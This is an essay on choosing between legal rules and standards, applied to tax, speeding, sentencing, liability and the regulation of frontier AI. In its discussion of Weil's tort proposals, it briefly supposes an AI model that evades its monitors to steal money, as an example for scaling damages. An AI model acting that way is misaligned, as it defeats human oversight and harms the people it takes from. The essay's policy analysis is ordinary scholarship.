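Accounting tests can be reformed one at a time because each covers a fairly narrow subject. A tax code covers almost everything a business does, and taxpayers can search all of it for a rule that produces the wrong result. David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that this undermines the usual advice about when to write rules. On Kaplow's reasoning, a rare situation is not worth writing a rule for, and a simple rule that handles it badly does little harm. In tax, a rule that handles a rare transaction badly gives people a reason to carry it out, so it stops being rare.

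In 1989 Colgate-Palmolive used a Treasury regulation to create a tax loss. The regulation covered unusual sales in which the buyer would pay over several years, in amounts that couldn't be known in advance. It required the seller to spread the cost of the asset evenly over those years. A partnership between Colgate and a foreign bank bought some notes and sold them a few weeks later, mostly for cash, with the rest to be paid in amounts that depended on future interest rates. Most of the money arrived in the first year, but the partnership could subtract only a sixth of the cost that year, so it had a large gain on paper and a matching loss to come. Most of the gain went to the bank, which owed no US tax on it. Colgate then took over most of the partnership and claimed the loss. In 1998 a federal appeals court disallowed the loss because the deal had no economic substance.

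If the Treasury relies on rules alone, it has to anticipate such schemes or amend the rules after each one, and every amendment gives planners more text to study. Weisbach thought that an anti-abuse standard could keep the whole law simpler, because drafters could leave rare transactions to it. The legal scholar Saul Levmore noted this link between standards and simplicity in his comment on the article, *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*. He also pointed out that the government can invoke anti-abuse provisions against a taxpayer who has followed the letter of a rule, but a taxpayer whom the letter treats harshly cannot invoke them against the government.

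### Backing a rule with a standard

The usual fix is to keep the rule for ordinary cases and add an anti-avoidance standard, which lets a court or tax authority disregard a transaction that follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. In 1995 the Treasury issued a general anti-avoidance regulation for partnerships. In 2010 Congress enacted the economic substance doctrine, a test that judges had developed. To pass it, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial reason for it other than tax. An airline could still rely on a fixed depreciation schedule for its aircraft, but a deal like Colgate's would fail the test.

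Anti-abuse doctrines prevent people from fully relying on the rule. According to Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, judges who read statutes by their text have increasingly rejected or limited the doctrines for this reason. Their critics reply that without the doctrines, courts legitimate abusive tax shelters. The doctrines are also hard to apply consistently. According to Choi (2019), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, courts have traditionally framed them as lists of factors about the taxpayer's conduct, leaving out the statute allegedly abused. Some judges consider the statute anyway, with confusing results. Choi proposes treating the doctrines as presumptions about how to read a tax statute, which would tie them to the rule at issue.

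*When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article on financial derivatives, favors clear lines even though they "almost always invite new forms of tax planning". It criticizes an alternative that leaves honest planners uncertain while the authorities often fail to pursue flagrant abuse. That objection is partly about enforcement, because a standard deters the buyer of a tax shelter only if an audit is likely enough to worry about. Otherwise the buyer can get a lawyer's opinion as protection against penalties and hope that nobody audits the return.

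How much uncertainty is worth tolerating depends on how much loss each kind of error causes. If a court wrongly allows a $1 million tax benefit, the government loses about as much as an honest taxpayer would lose if the court wrongly denied it. The threshold for intervention is then about a 50 percent probability of avoidance, and judges have good reason to hesitate in close cases. Where a missed danger does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, an anti-avoidance standard is worth having even if it often catches harmless conduct. The standard still needs an adjudicator who can recognize avoidance and act before the harm occurs.

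### Firms that hide what compliance costs them

Standards can be gamed as well. If a regulator waits to see what firms do before settling what the law requires, firms have a reason to behave in whatever way will earn a lenient requirement. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) examined this problem in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. They modeled a regulator who knows how much a precaution benefits the public but not what it costs each firm. Their main example is the capital that banks must hold as protection against failure.

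This example restates the model's abstract units in dollars. Suppose a precaution is worth $50 million to the public for each firm that adopts it. It costs some firms $10 million and others $100 million, so only the low-cost firms should adopt it, but the law must set one requirement for everyone. The regulator doesn't know what share of firms have low costs and treats every share from none to all as equally likely.

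Under a rule, the regulator must decide at once whether to require the precaution. Its average expected cost is $55 million, more than the benefit, so the best rule requires nothing and gains nothing. Under a standard, the regulator announces a general duty of care and watches what firms do. Firms with low costs tend to adopt the precaution, because each guesses that other firms have low costs too and that a strict requirement is coming. Firms with high costs tend to hold back, because each guesses that other firms have high costs too and that no such requirement is coming. If more than 55 percent adopt the precaution, the regulator requires it of everyone, and otherwise it requires it of no one. Firms that guessed wrong pay $5 million to change course. Even after those costs, the standard gains an average of $7.6 million per firm. The gain falls to $4.6 million if the regulator knows more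 at the outset, in this case that the share of low-cost firms is more likely to be near half than near either extreme.

This works because no single firm is large enough to influence the requirement. If there is only one firm, it knows that the regulator will judge costs by its behavior. If it adopted the precaution only when its costs were low, the regulator would treat holding back as proof of high costs and excuse the firm. The firm would therefore hold back even when its costs were low, and it wouldn't have to lie about them to be excused.

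The regulator can order the firm to add the precaution later, but the threat is believable only if adding it late costs less than the benefit. Suppose changing course costs $45 million. Adding the precaution late then costs even a low-cost firm $55 million, more than the $50 million benefit. The firm knows that a regulator who weighs costs and benefits will not order it, so it leaves the precaution out and the standard gains nothing. If there is an 80 percent chance that the firm has low costs, a rule requiring the precaution from the start gains $22 million on average.

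If a change costs $20 million instead, the standard does better than the rule, gaining $28 million. The regulator would now find it worthwhile to give a low-cost firm a late order, so the firm adopts the precaution at the start to avoid one. The regulator can then set a lenient requirement, knowing that only a high-cost firm will pay $20 million to drop the precaution. Kotowski and colleagues therefore favor a rule for large firms that probably have low costs and would find it very expensive to change course later, rather than for all large firms.

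Frontier AI developers are few and large, so they have more scope for this kind of posturing than a thousand small banks would. How hard it is to change course depends on how they release their models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often add a safeguard after release, but one that has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. The case for settling a requirement in advance is therefore stronger for published weights, if the regulator has some reason to think that compliance would cost little.

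The model also assumes that the regulator knows what the precaution is worth, which Kotowski and colleagues admit is very difficult even for bank capital. The value of a safeguard against a catastrophe that has never happened would be even harder to know. They suggest that combining a rule with a standard may often work better than using either alone. The rule could exclude the lowest level of care in advance, and the standard could choose among the remaining levels once firms' behavior has revealed something about their costs. A large firm could still take less care in order to influence the final requirement, but it could not go below the minimum set by the rule.

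## How predictable each form is and how people comply

A vague law can make a company more careful or less careful, depending on how well the company can guess what an adjudicator will later require.

### Montana's speed limit without a number

After Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime limit for cars. State law called its replacement the "basic rule", but it was a standard that required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper". Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) lists the factors drivers had to consider, including traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, and the width and surface of the road, but doesn't specify how much each one counts.

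On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko for eight miles at a steady 85 mph. Stanko was driving a nearly new sports car in daylight on a road that was dry and almost empty, but narrow, with hills and curves. The patrolman thought 85 mph was unreasonable there and gave him a ticket, but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. Two juries convicted Stanko, and he appealed.

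Judges on Montana's supreme court asked the state's attorney general how fast somebody could legally drive a new car on a clear day with little traffic. He said it depended on the place and ultimately on the officer's discretion. About 190 officers patrolled the roads, and none had guidelines on what speed broke the law. When a judge asked whether a driver simply didn't know what speed was legal, he replied, "You don't know, but you have a lot of good guidance".

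In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed provision as too vague. To find a reasonable speed for that road, a driver would have had to calculate sight and stopping distances, a task highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign. The court also objected that the law left police officers and juries to decide state policy one case at a time. Three of the seven judges dissented, according to *Montana's Speed Law Too Vague, Court Says* (Deseret News, 1998).

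The court said that the state could still punish people for reckless driving, which is also a standard. *The Legendary Montanabahn* (Flathead Beacon, 2015) reports that it upheld two other penalties against Stanko, for driving at 117 and 121 mph on a two-lane highway. "Reckless" is no more precise than "reasonable", but a driver doing 121 mph on such a road can predict what a court will think. Standards are hardest to predict for people whose conduct is close to the line between legal and illegal.

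The legislature soon restored a numerical limit, 75 mph on interstate highways. The vague law's effect on safety is unclear. In 1997, 265 people died on Montana's roads, the most since the early 1980s, and Deseret News' *Sky No Longer the Limit on Montanabahn* reports that support for fixed limits grew as deaths rose. But Flathead Beacon describes the deaths over the whole period as mostly in line with historical trends. Montana had also allowed higher speeds when it made the law vaguer, so the death totals can't separate the two effects.

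### Too much care or too little

Economic models of law often assume that people know what the law requires when they act. Calfee and Craswell dropped that assumption in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and published their analysis in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They found that uncertainty has two opposing effects. It gives a company less reason to take care, because a careless company may escape liability, but it also gives the company more reason, because each bit of extra care improves its chance of paying nothing.

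Suppose a company can choose light, medium or heavy care. Light care costs it $2 million and leaves other people with an expected harm of $14 million. Medium care costs $6 million and leaves $8 million of expected harm, while heavy care costs $8 million and leaves $7 million. Medium care is best for society because the cost and the harm add up to $14 million, compared with $16 million for light care and $15 million for heavy. If a court finds that the company took too little care, the company pays for all the harm. The table gives the company's expected cost, including damages.

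| What the company knows (chance of liability under light, medium and heavy care) | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court requires medium care (100%, 0%, 0%) | $16m | $6m | $8m |
| It has a rough idea (90%, 50%, 10%) | $14.6m | $10m | $8.7m |
| It has almost no idea (55%, 50%, 45%) | $9.7m | $10m | $11.15m |

The company takes medium care if it knows the requirement, heavy care if it has a rough idea of it, and light care if it has almost no idea. The court is equally strict on average in both uncertain cases, with medium care carrying a 50 percent chance of liability, so the choice between heavy and light care depends on how much the company can change its odds of liability. With a rough idea, moving from medium to heavy care costs $2 million more but saves $3.3 million in expected damages. With almost no idea, dropping from medium to light care saves $4 million and adds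 only $3.7 million in expected damages.

In Calfee and Craswell's notation, x is the amount of risk a company imposes on others and x\* is the right amount. L(x) is the expected harm, and F(x) is the probability that a court will hold the company liable. The company will take too much care if

F′(x\*) × L(x\*) > [1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*)

and too little if the inequality runs the other way. F′ and L′ are the rates at which the chance of liability and the harm increase with risk. The left side is what the company gains by improving its odds of paying nothing, and the right side is the part of any additional harm that it expects to leave to somebody else. If nobody can predict the court, F is almost flat, F′ is close to zero, and the company takes too little care.

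The result also depends on what a slight breach costs. If a liable company pays only for the harm beyond what a compliant company would have caused, a slight breach costs it almost nothing, so it has no reason to pay for a margin of safety, and uncertainty can only reduce care. But companies that dislike risk will pay for a wider margin than the table implies.

A traditional remedy for weak deterrence is to raise the penalty to offset the chance of escaping it, so that if half of all violators escape, the others pay double. In the example, doubling the damages works for the company with almost no idea what the court wants, because medium care becomes its cheapest choice at $14 million. The company with a rough idea was already taking too much care, and doubling the damages only makes heavy care more attractive. A legislature therefore has to know how uncertain people are to tell whether a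 heavier penalty will help.

Taking more care does not necessarily improve the odds of having obeyed the law. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that lower uncertainty tends to lead people to take more compliant positions and leaves them with larger private gains. The example fits this argument, because from the bottom row of the table to the top, the chance that the company's chosen level of care turns out to be lawful rises from 45 percent to 90 percent and then to 100, and its expected cost falls from $9.7 million to $6 million.

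### How much judges differ

Part of the uncertainty is about which judge will hear the case. The best measurements come from US federal sentencing, because many courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Large differences between judges' average sentences must therefore come from the judges or from how others respond to them. In the 1970s these judges had very wide discretion, and a 1974 study found that one judge would have given a defendant three years while another would have given the same defendant twenty.

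Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission to write the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which gave judges an effectively mandatory range of sentences. Anderson, Stith and Kling estimated that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17 percent in 1986–87, just before the Guidelines, to 11 percent in 1988–93. In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. In 2007 it told appeals courts to defer to judges who departed from them.

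Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them and found that the differences between judges had doubled since *Booker*. Yang's 2013 draft of the article used a larger sample from 2000 to 2009. In that sample, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than roughly five in six colleagues) received 2.6 extra months in prison before *Booker* and 5.3 extra months after the 2007 decisions.

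Yang found signs that prosecutors also contributed to the variation by choosing whether to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences according to which judge had the case. The comparison also understates the gap between a rule and a pure standard, because judges still had the Guidelines to consult after 2005. Judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the Guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory system.

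People want more from sentencing than consistency. In a 2010 survey, 75 percent of federal trial judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the mandatory one, though judges might be expected to favor their own discretion. Many critics feared that this discretion would let in racial bias, and the evidence conflicts. *Free at Last?* (Yang 2015) found that after *Booker* black defendants received two months more in prison compared with white defendants. But a study described in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013) followed cases from arrest to sentencing, separated the effect of the decision from existing trends, and found no evidence that racial disparity had increased.

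### People who misjudge the law

The company in the table knows its own odds, but real people tend to misjudge theirs. Korobkin used psychological experiments to work out what this means for legal form. In one set of experiments, people who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favored whichever side they were playing. A driver with this self-serving bias will tend to believe that his own speed is reasonable, but if he is driving at 70, he can hardly believe that he is under a limit of 55.

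A little of this overconfidence might help by offsetting excessive caution. If the company with a rough idea of the court's view believes its chance of liability is half the true figure, it takes medium care, which is the right amount. If it believes the chance is a third of the true figure, it takes light care, which is too little.

Adjudicators are prone to hindsight bias. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, and even well-trained decision makers struggle to avoid this. A court that judges precautions after a disaster may therefore condemn a company that was reasonably careful. A court that applies a rule doesn't have to decide whether the precautions were reasonable. Korobkin thought the problem would be less serious if a standard referred to the normal practice of a trade, which a court can establish without asking how foreseeable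 the accident was.

Rules can also change what people think is decent behavior. If a rule bans noise above 100 decibels at night, considerate people learn what their neighbors expect, and some will turn the music down without fearing a fine. But they may also infer that 99 decibels is neighborly, even if it keeps the street awake. A ban on unreasonable noise gives less guidance, but it does not imply that 99 decibels is fine.

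### Custom and reputation

Singer (2013), in *The Rule of Reason in Property Law*, disputes the assumption made so far that rules are at least predictable, because many people base their expectations on custom and never read the rule. Suppose two neighbors have treated an old fence as their boundary for forty years, and a survey shows that the deeds put the line ten feet to one side. A rule that recognizes only written transfers of land would give one of them a strip that neither thought was his, while a standard that protects long-settled expectations would keep the fence as the boundary, as both expected.

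Singer adds that standards are less vague in practice than on paper, since courts give them content through precedents, typical examples and presumptions. His other main evidence is the American subprime mortgage crisis. The law was quite clear that lenders had to put property transactions in writing and record them in a public registry. Many banks bypassed the registries and documented their transfers carelessly, which led to many disputed titles and lawsuits. This problem differs from the fence example because the banks could easily have found out what the rules were. The episode mainly shows that a clear rule gives little certainty if large firms neglect it.

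Custom can also make people do more than a standard requires. Eric Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, argued that people who can't tell what a standard requires will do whatever they think signals that they are responsible. He took an example from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. When Western motorcycle helmets first appeared in the Soviet Union, the government didn't outlaw them, but official newspapers mocked their wearers. By the early 1960s motorcyclists were wearing helmets only at night, when the authorities were less likely to notice. They went back to wearing them by day once Soviet factories began making helmets.

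Posner expected a milder version of this wherever courts enforce standards. He thought people would follow a rule to the letter, sometimes defeating its purpose, but overcomply with a standard to look good, though he called these points speculative. Whether the conformity is useful depends on what people copy, and the Soviet motorcyclists copied something dangerous.

### Well-advised firms in a field without custom

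The handful of companies that build frontier AI models employ good lawyers and will certainly read any statute that applies to them, so a rule is unlikely to surprise them the way it surprises Singer's landowners. They also lack most of what makes standards predictable in property law. Landlords and courts have had generations to work out what makes an apartment habitable, but nobody has comparable experience in judging how much testing a new kind of model needs.

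This could put developers in the bottom row of the table, where a company has almost no idea what a court will require. Calfee and Craswell thought people were most likely to take too little care when the right amount of care would reduce the risk almost to zero, as it presumably would for a catastrophe. A court would struggle to tell a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster from a 1-in-1,000 chance, so a developer that paid for the lower risk might hardly improve its legal position.

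A standard that gave developers a rough idea of what it required would be much less worrying. They would take more care than necessary, but the public may be content with that if a missed danger does a thousand times as much harm as a needless delay. But these companies are famous and care about looking responsible, so by Posner's argument they might all publish the same impressive test reports because courts would expect them, whether or not the tests find anything.

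Developers may prefer a strict rule to a vague standard. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. The company in the example would also prefer a clear rule, even one that demanded heavy care. Complying would cost it $8 million, compared with the $8.7 million it expects to pay when it has only a rough idea of what the court wants and the $9.7 million it expects to pay when it has almost none. A legislature could therefore require more care than would be ideal and still leave the company better off. But the legislature would have to describe heavy care in advance, and it may know less than the developers about what that involves for a new kind of model.

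## Harm that cannot be judged or repaired afterwards

In Calfee and Craswell's analysis, the company pays for all the harm a court blames on it. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to do that, and many victims might not be alive to sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell studied when the threat of a lawsuit stops working. He compared liability, which makes injurers pay after an accident, with safety regulation, which requires them to take specified precautions beforehand.

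### Liability or regulation

On Shavell's account, the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Companies often understand their own activities better than an agency does, which favors liability because liability lets them choose their own precautions. Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only when somebody is harmed, while a regulator has to keep checking companies that never hurt anyone.

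Shavell thought the law broadly followed this pattern, with courts handling everyday accidents and agencies regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

AI developers know much more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. The other considerations mostly favor regulation when the harm is catastrophic. If terrorists made a pathogen with the help of three chatbots and a textbook, the victims' families would struggle to prove which of those sources mattered. A regulator would also have few frontier developers to inspect.

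### A bill too large to pay

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion does something with a probability p of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is p × $1 trillion, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most p × $50 billion, which is 5 percent of the expected harm whatever p is.

If p is 0.1 percent and a safeguard would halve it, the safeguard prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the firm only $25 million in expected damages. A firm that cares only about money will leave out the safeguard if it costs $100 million. Making the law clearer would not help, because the firm would make the same choice even if it knew exactly what care the law required and was certain to lose in court.

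Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this into a formula. A firm that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. Society wants to minimize x + p(x)h. The firm has assets y and a probability q of being sued if it does harm, so it minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

With the figures above, a firm that is certain to be sued stops spending on care when another dollar would still prevent $20 of expected harm. If the chance of a lawsuit is only 50%, it stops when another dollar would still prevent $40. Raising the damages to offset that chance would not help, because the original damages would already take everything the firm has.

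A firm worth $500 billion would do better, since it could expect to pay up to half. But much of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits, and few investors would still expect them after a disaster.

Regulation is also imperfect in the model, because the regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do and sets one level of care, suited to the average firm. Less dangerous firms then take too much care and more dangerous firms too little. Regulation still beats liability if firms have few enough assets or a good enough chance of escaping a lawsuit, or if they all pose similar risks.

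It is often best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower safety minimum than it would without liability, because the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous firms above it. But if damages would cover only a tiny share of the harm, no firm goes beyond the minimum and liability adds nothing. The same AI developer could be in both positions, because it could pay for the harm if its model deleted a customer's records but not if the model helped start a pandemic.

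### Deciding early and enforcing early

A lawmaker can settle the content of a law early or late, and officials can enforce it early or late, in any combination. So Shavell's comparison of regulation with liability is not necessarily an argument for rules, even though regulation may suggest rules and liability may suggest standards.

| | Enforced before harm | Enforced after harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Content settled in advance** | A ticket for driving at 70 in a 55 mph zone | A fixed fine for each barrel of oil spilled |
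| **Content settled case by case** | A decision on whether a new drug is safe enough to sell | A lawsuit over whether a driver took reasonable care |

The Montana patrolman who ticketed Rudy Stanko enforced a standard before any harm occurred. Licensing does this systematically. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to test the drug in the laboratory and in human trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. No table lists in advance which side effects are tolerable for which disease, so the agency has to weigh each drug's benefits against its risks. Similarly, a company needs permission both to build a nuclear plant and to operate it. Nuclear law also contains many detailed rules, but someone still has to judge the particular plant.

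Licensing also avoids some of the problems that standards cause in court. An official who reviews a model before release doesn't know how things will turn out, so hindsight can't distort the decision. The developer gets an answer before it acts and doesn't have to guess what a jury will think, though it may still have spent heavily on training before it learns it can't release the model. The official also has to decide without the evidence an accident would have supplied.

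The prospect of catastrophe is therefore a reason to enforce the law early, whether it is a rule or a standard. It favors a rule only if the licensing decision would be unreliable, slow or open to pressure. In the earlier example with 100 models, the fixed rule did better than an examiner who missed more than about 31 percent of the dangerous ones. A slow examiner can hold up a harmless model that a rule would have cleared immediately. A company that has spent billions on a model will push the examiner hard to approve it.

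Licensing has to come before the harm, and a model could do damage inside the company before anyone applies to release it. Mark and Scher (2025) therefore consider licenses for training a model as well as for releasing one in *Governing AI R&D*. An official deciding whether training may begin has no finished model to test and must rely on forecasts and quantities known in advance, such as the planned training compute. Earlier licensing decisions will therefore tend to look more like applying a rule.

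### Limits and charges

A government could also charge for risk in advance. Shavell points out that a company can pay a tax based on expected harm even if it couldn't pay for the actual harm. A company that creates a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster could pay a $1 billion tax, though it could never pay the $1 trillion. The difficulty is that someone has to estimate the probability of the disaster to set the tax.

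In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a fixed limit is better than a fixed charge. Suppose factories dump a chemical into a lake whose fish survive 100 tons a year but die if there is much more. The regulator wants to keep the total to 90 tons but doesn't know how much it costs factories to cut back. It charges $500 a ton, expecting that to be enough. If cutting back is more expensive than it thought, the factories pay the charge and dump 120 tons, killing fish that a limit of 90 tons would have saved.

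Now suppose every ton does $500 of harm, whether it is the first or the hundredth. The charge is then better, because each factory cuts back when doing so costs less than $500 a ton and otherwise pays for the damage. A fixed limit might force cuts that cost far more than the harm they prevent.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, restates the test in terms of slopes. Let b be how steeply the benefit of one more ton of cuts falls as factories cut more, and c how steeply its cost rises. If σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs, the advantage of a charge over a limit in the simplest version of the 1974 model is

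Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c².

The charge is better if c is larger than b, and the limit is better if b is larger. For the lake, b is enormous near 100 tons, so the limit is better there.

If the danger from AI rises suddenly at some level of capability, that seems to favor a hard limit. Kaplow and Shavell, in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002), object that Weitzman's case for limits assumes a single tax rate. A regulator could instead match the charge to the harm, with a modest charge for the first 100 tons of pollution and a ruinous one after that. Their objection is weaker for catastrophes, because a firm that can't pay a ruinous charge has little reason to fear a larger one.

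Weitzman's result also applies only to things that a regulator can measure, and nobody can measure the danger from an AI model in units like tons. Nobody knows where the equivalent of the 100-ton point is, either. More importantly, a limit of 90 tons and a charge of $500 a ton are both rules, so the result can help a legislature decide what kind of rule to write, but not whether a standard would be better.

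### Charging for the catastrophe before it happens

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to reform liability rather than replace it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the harm done to the victim) in smaller cases.

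Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that its developer can afford, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected costs rise by 1 percent of $1 billion, which is also $10 million. The developer then has a reason to spend up to about $10 million on removing the risk of catastrophe, even though it could never pay for one.

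Weil would combine this with strict liability, under which an injurer pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. A court then does not have to decide what care was reasonable, which removes the uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell studied. Strict liability also covers decisions that negligence law tends to miss. Shavell observes that courts usually ask how carefully someone did something and seldom whether they should have done so much of it, and gives research and development as an example.

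Weil's plan also includes compulsory insurance. In the version described in Harvard's (2026) February advertisement for a talk by him, the required coverage would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages would address uninsurable risks. If the firm worth $50 billion had to buy another $50 billion of coverage, victims of the $1 trillion disaster could recover 10 percent instead of 5. The premiums might matter more than the payout, because an insurer that can inspect developers will charge careless ones more, which gives them a reason to improve before anything goes wrong. If the insurer can't tell careless developers from careful ones, insurance makes things worse, because developers no longer pay for their own accidents. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

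A developer might also avoid most of the punitive damages without making a catastrophe any less likely. It could cut the chance of the smaller accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, perhaps by stopping its model from deleting customers' files, and leave the risk of a pandemic unchanged. Its expected punitive damages would fall from $10 million to $1 million. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen and that developers might remove the warning signs without removing much of the danger. He proposes making the damages depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the larger one. A developer would then pay much more if its model evaded its monitors to steal money than if the model libeled somebody.

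That is a sensible refinement, but it gives the court two very hard things to estimate, the probability of the catastrophe and its connection with the accident. A licensing official would face much the same questions without an accident to learn from, but could stop the release. If no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe, no court imposes the damages. A developer could still fear them in advance, but only if it expects a smaller accident to end up in court.

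The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the harm to the victim will seldom be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $10 million of harm, the $1 billion penalty would be 100 times as large. A legislature could try a civil fine instead, but the Constitution forbids excessive fines too.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. His argument is strongest for accidents that developers can pay for. For the largest disasters, it depends on courts awarding very large sums for harm that hasn't happened.

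### Licensing AI models in the United States

Using aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants as examples, Mark and Scher concluded that a US licensing system for AI models could probably survive a court challenge if Congress created it. When they wrote in September 2025, no federal agency had the power to license models in general. An agency could not safely rely on an older law to do so, because the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer.

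Mark and Scher expect the slowness of rulemaking to be the largest obstacle. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major draft rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 if the rule is complicated, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. A developer with four releases a year would release two to four models in that time.

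Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps. Agencies can also skip public comment for good cause, as they did in 2003 with a rule that let the FAA revoke the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk. A court accepted that waiting would have been too dangerous.

This delay is mainly a drawback of rules, since an agency told to approve only acceptably safe models could judge each new one without rewriting its criteria. But constitutional protections for speech may prevent the agency from using such vague criteria.

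American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which instruct a machine and don't express ideas. The text a model writes for a user may count as the user's speech. If so, a licensing system would need clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

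The government would have a harder time banning publication of dangerous AI research, because it generally has to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal judge accepted that argument and stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A court order could likewise do little about model weights that people had already copied.

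Mark and Scher think that a license is easier to defend than such a ban, but its criteria could be too vague or too broad. A law that let officials refuse any model they thought unsafe might give them too much discretion. A rule against any model that discusses pathogens would be clear, but it would stop students from asking about influenza. If a court decided that the safety tests restricted speech because of its content, the government would have to show that they restricted little more than necessary, so an overbroad rule could be unconstitutional as well as wasteful. Mark and Scher suggest that regulators start with the categories of severe risk that OpenAI and Anthropic have already defined in their safety frameworks.

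## How rules limit discretion and how they give way

An official with the discretion to refuse any AI model that seems unsafe can also approve any model that seems safe enough, and may do so by mistake or under pressure from the developer. A rule limits this discretion only if the official follows it even when the result seems wrong.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer bases his account of rules on entrenchment. A rule generalizes about a class of cases, and the generalization is "entrenched" if people follow it even where its purpose, consulted directly, would point the other way. Greenawalt (1997), in *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, discusses Schauer's example of a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbances. Suppose a customer brings an old dog that will sleep under the table. The ban is entrenched if the manager turns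 the dog away despite agreeing that it will disturb nobody, and only a rule of thumb if the manager lets it in for that reason. Turning away a snarling dog would not show whether the ban is entrenched, because the ban and its purpose both exclude it.

A manager could also take the middle course that Schauer calls "rule-sensitive particularism". This manager weighs the value of having a firm rule, such as fewer arguments at the door, but still lets the dog in if that value seems small today. The manager therefore decides each time how much the rule should count, which an entrenched rule would not allow.

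A rule can be entrenched without being absolute. Schauer thinks American judges generally treat rules as strong presumptions, meaning that they look briefly at the wider circumstances and apply the rule unless they see an obvious reason not to.

### Why accept a wrong answer

Schauer's main argument is that fallible officials may make fewer mistakes by following a rule than by judging each case on its merits. Suppose they get six decisions in a thousand wrong with the rule and ten wrong without it. Each of the six is a good argument for an exception. But officials who feel free to make exceptions will also make them where the rule was right, because they can't tell when it is wrong reliably enough to reduce the total number of errors. An official who knows this might sensibly give up the power to make exceptions.

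As in the earlier example of the 100 models, the harm done by each mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes. Schauer thinks that whether rules do better in this comparison depends on who is deciding, and about what.

Regulated companies may also give officials private reasons to make exceptions. In April 1987 five US senators met federal regulators about Lincoln Savings, whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised large sums for their campaigns and causes. Examiners in San Francisco soon recommended that the government take Lincoln over. Their superiors in Washington took the case away, and Lincoln stayed open until 1989, when its collapse cost taxpayers more than $2 billion. If a rule had required the takeover, regulators would have had less discretion for the senators to influence. Keating could still have lobbied Congress to change the rule, but he would have needed a majority in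 a public vote.

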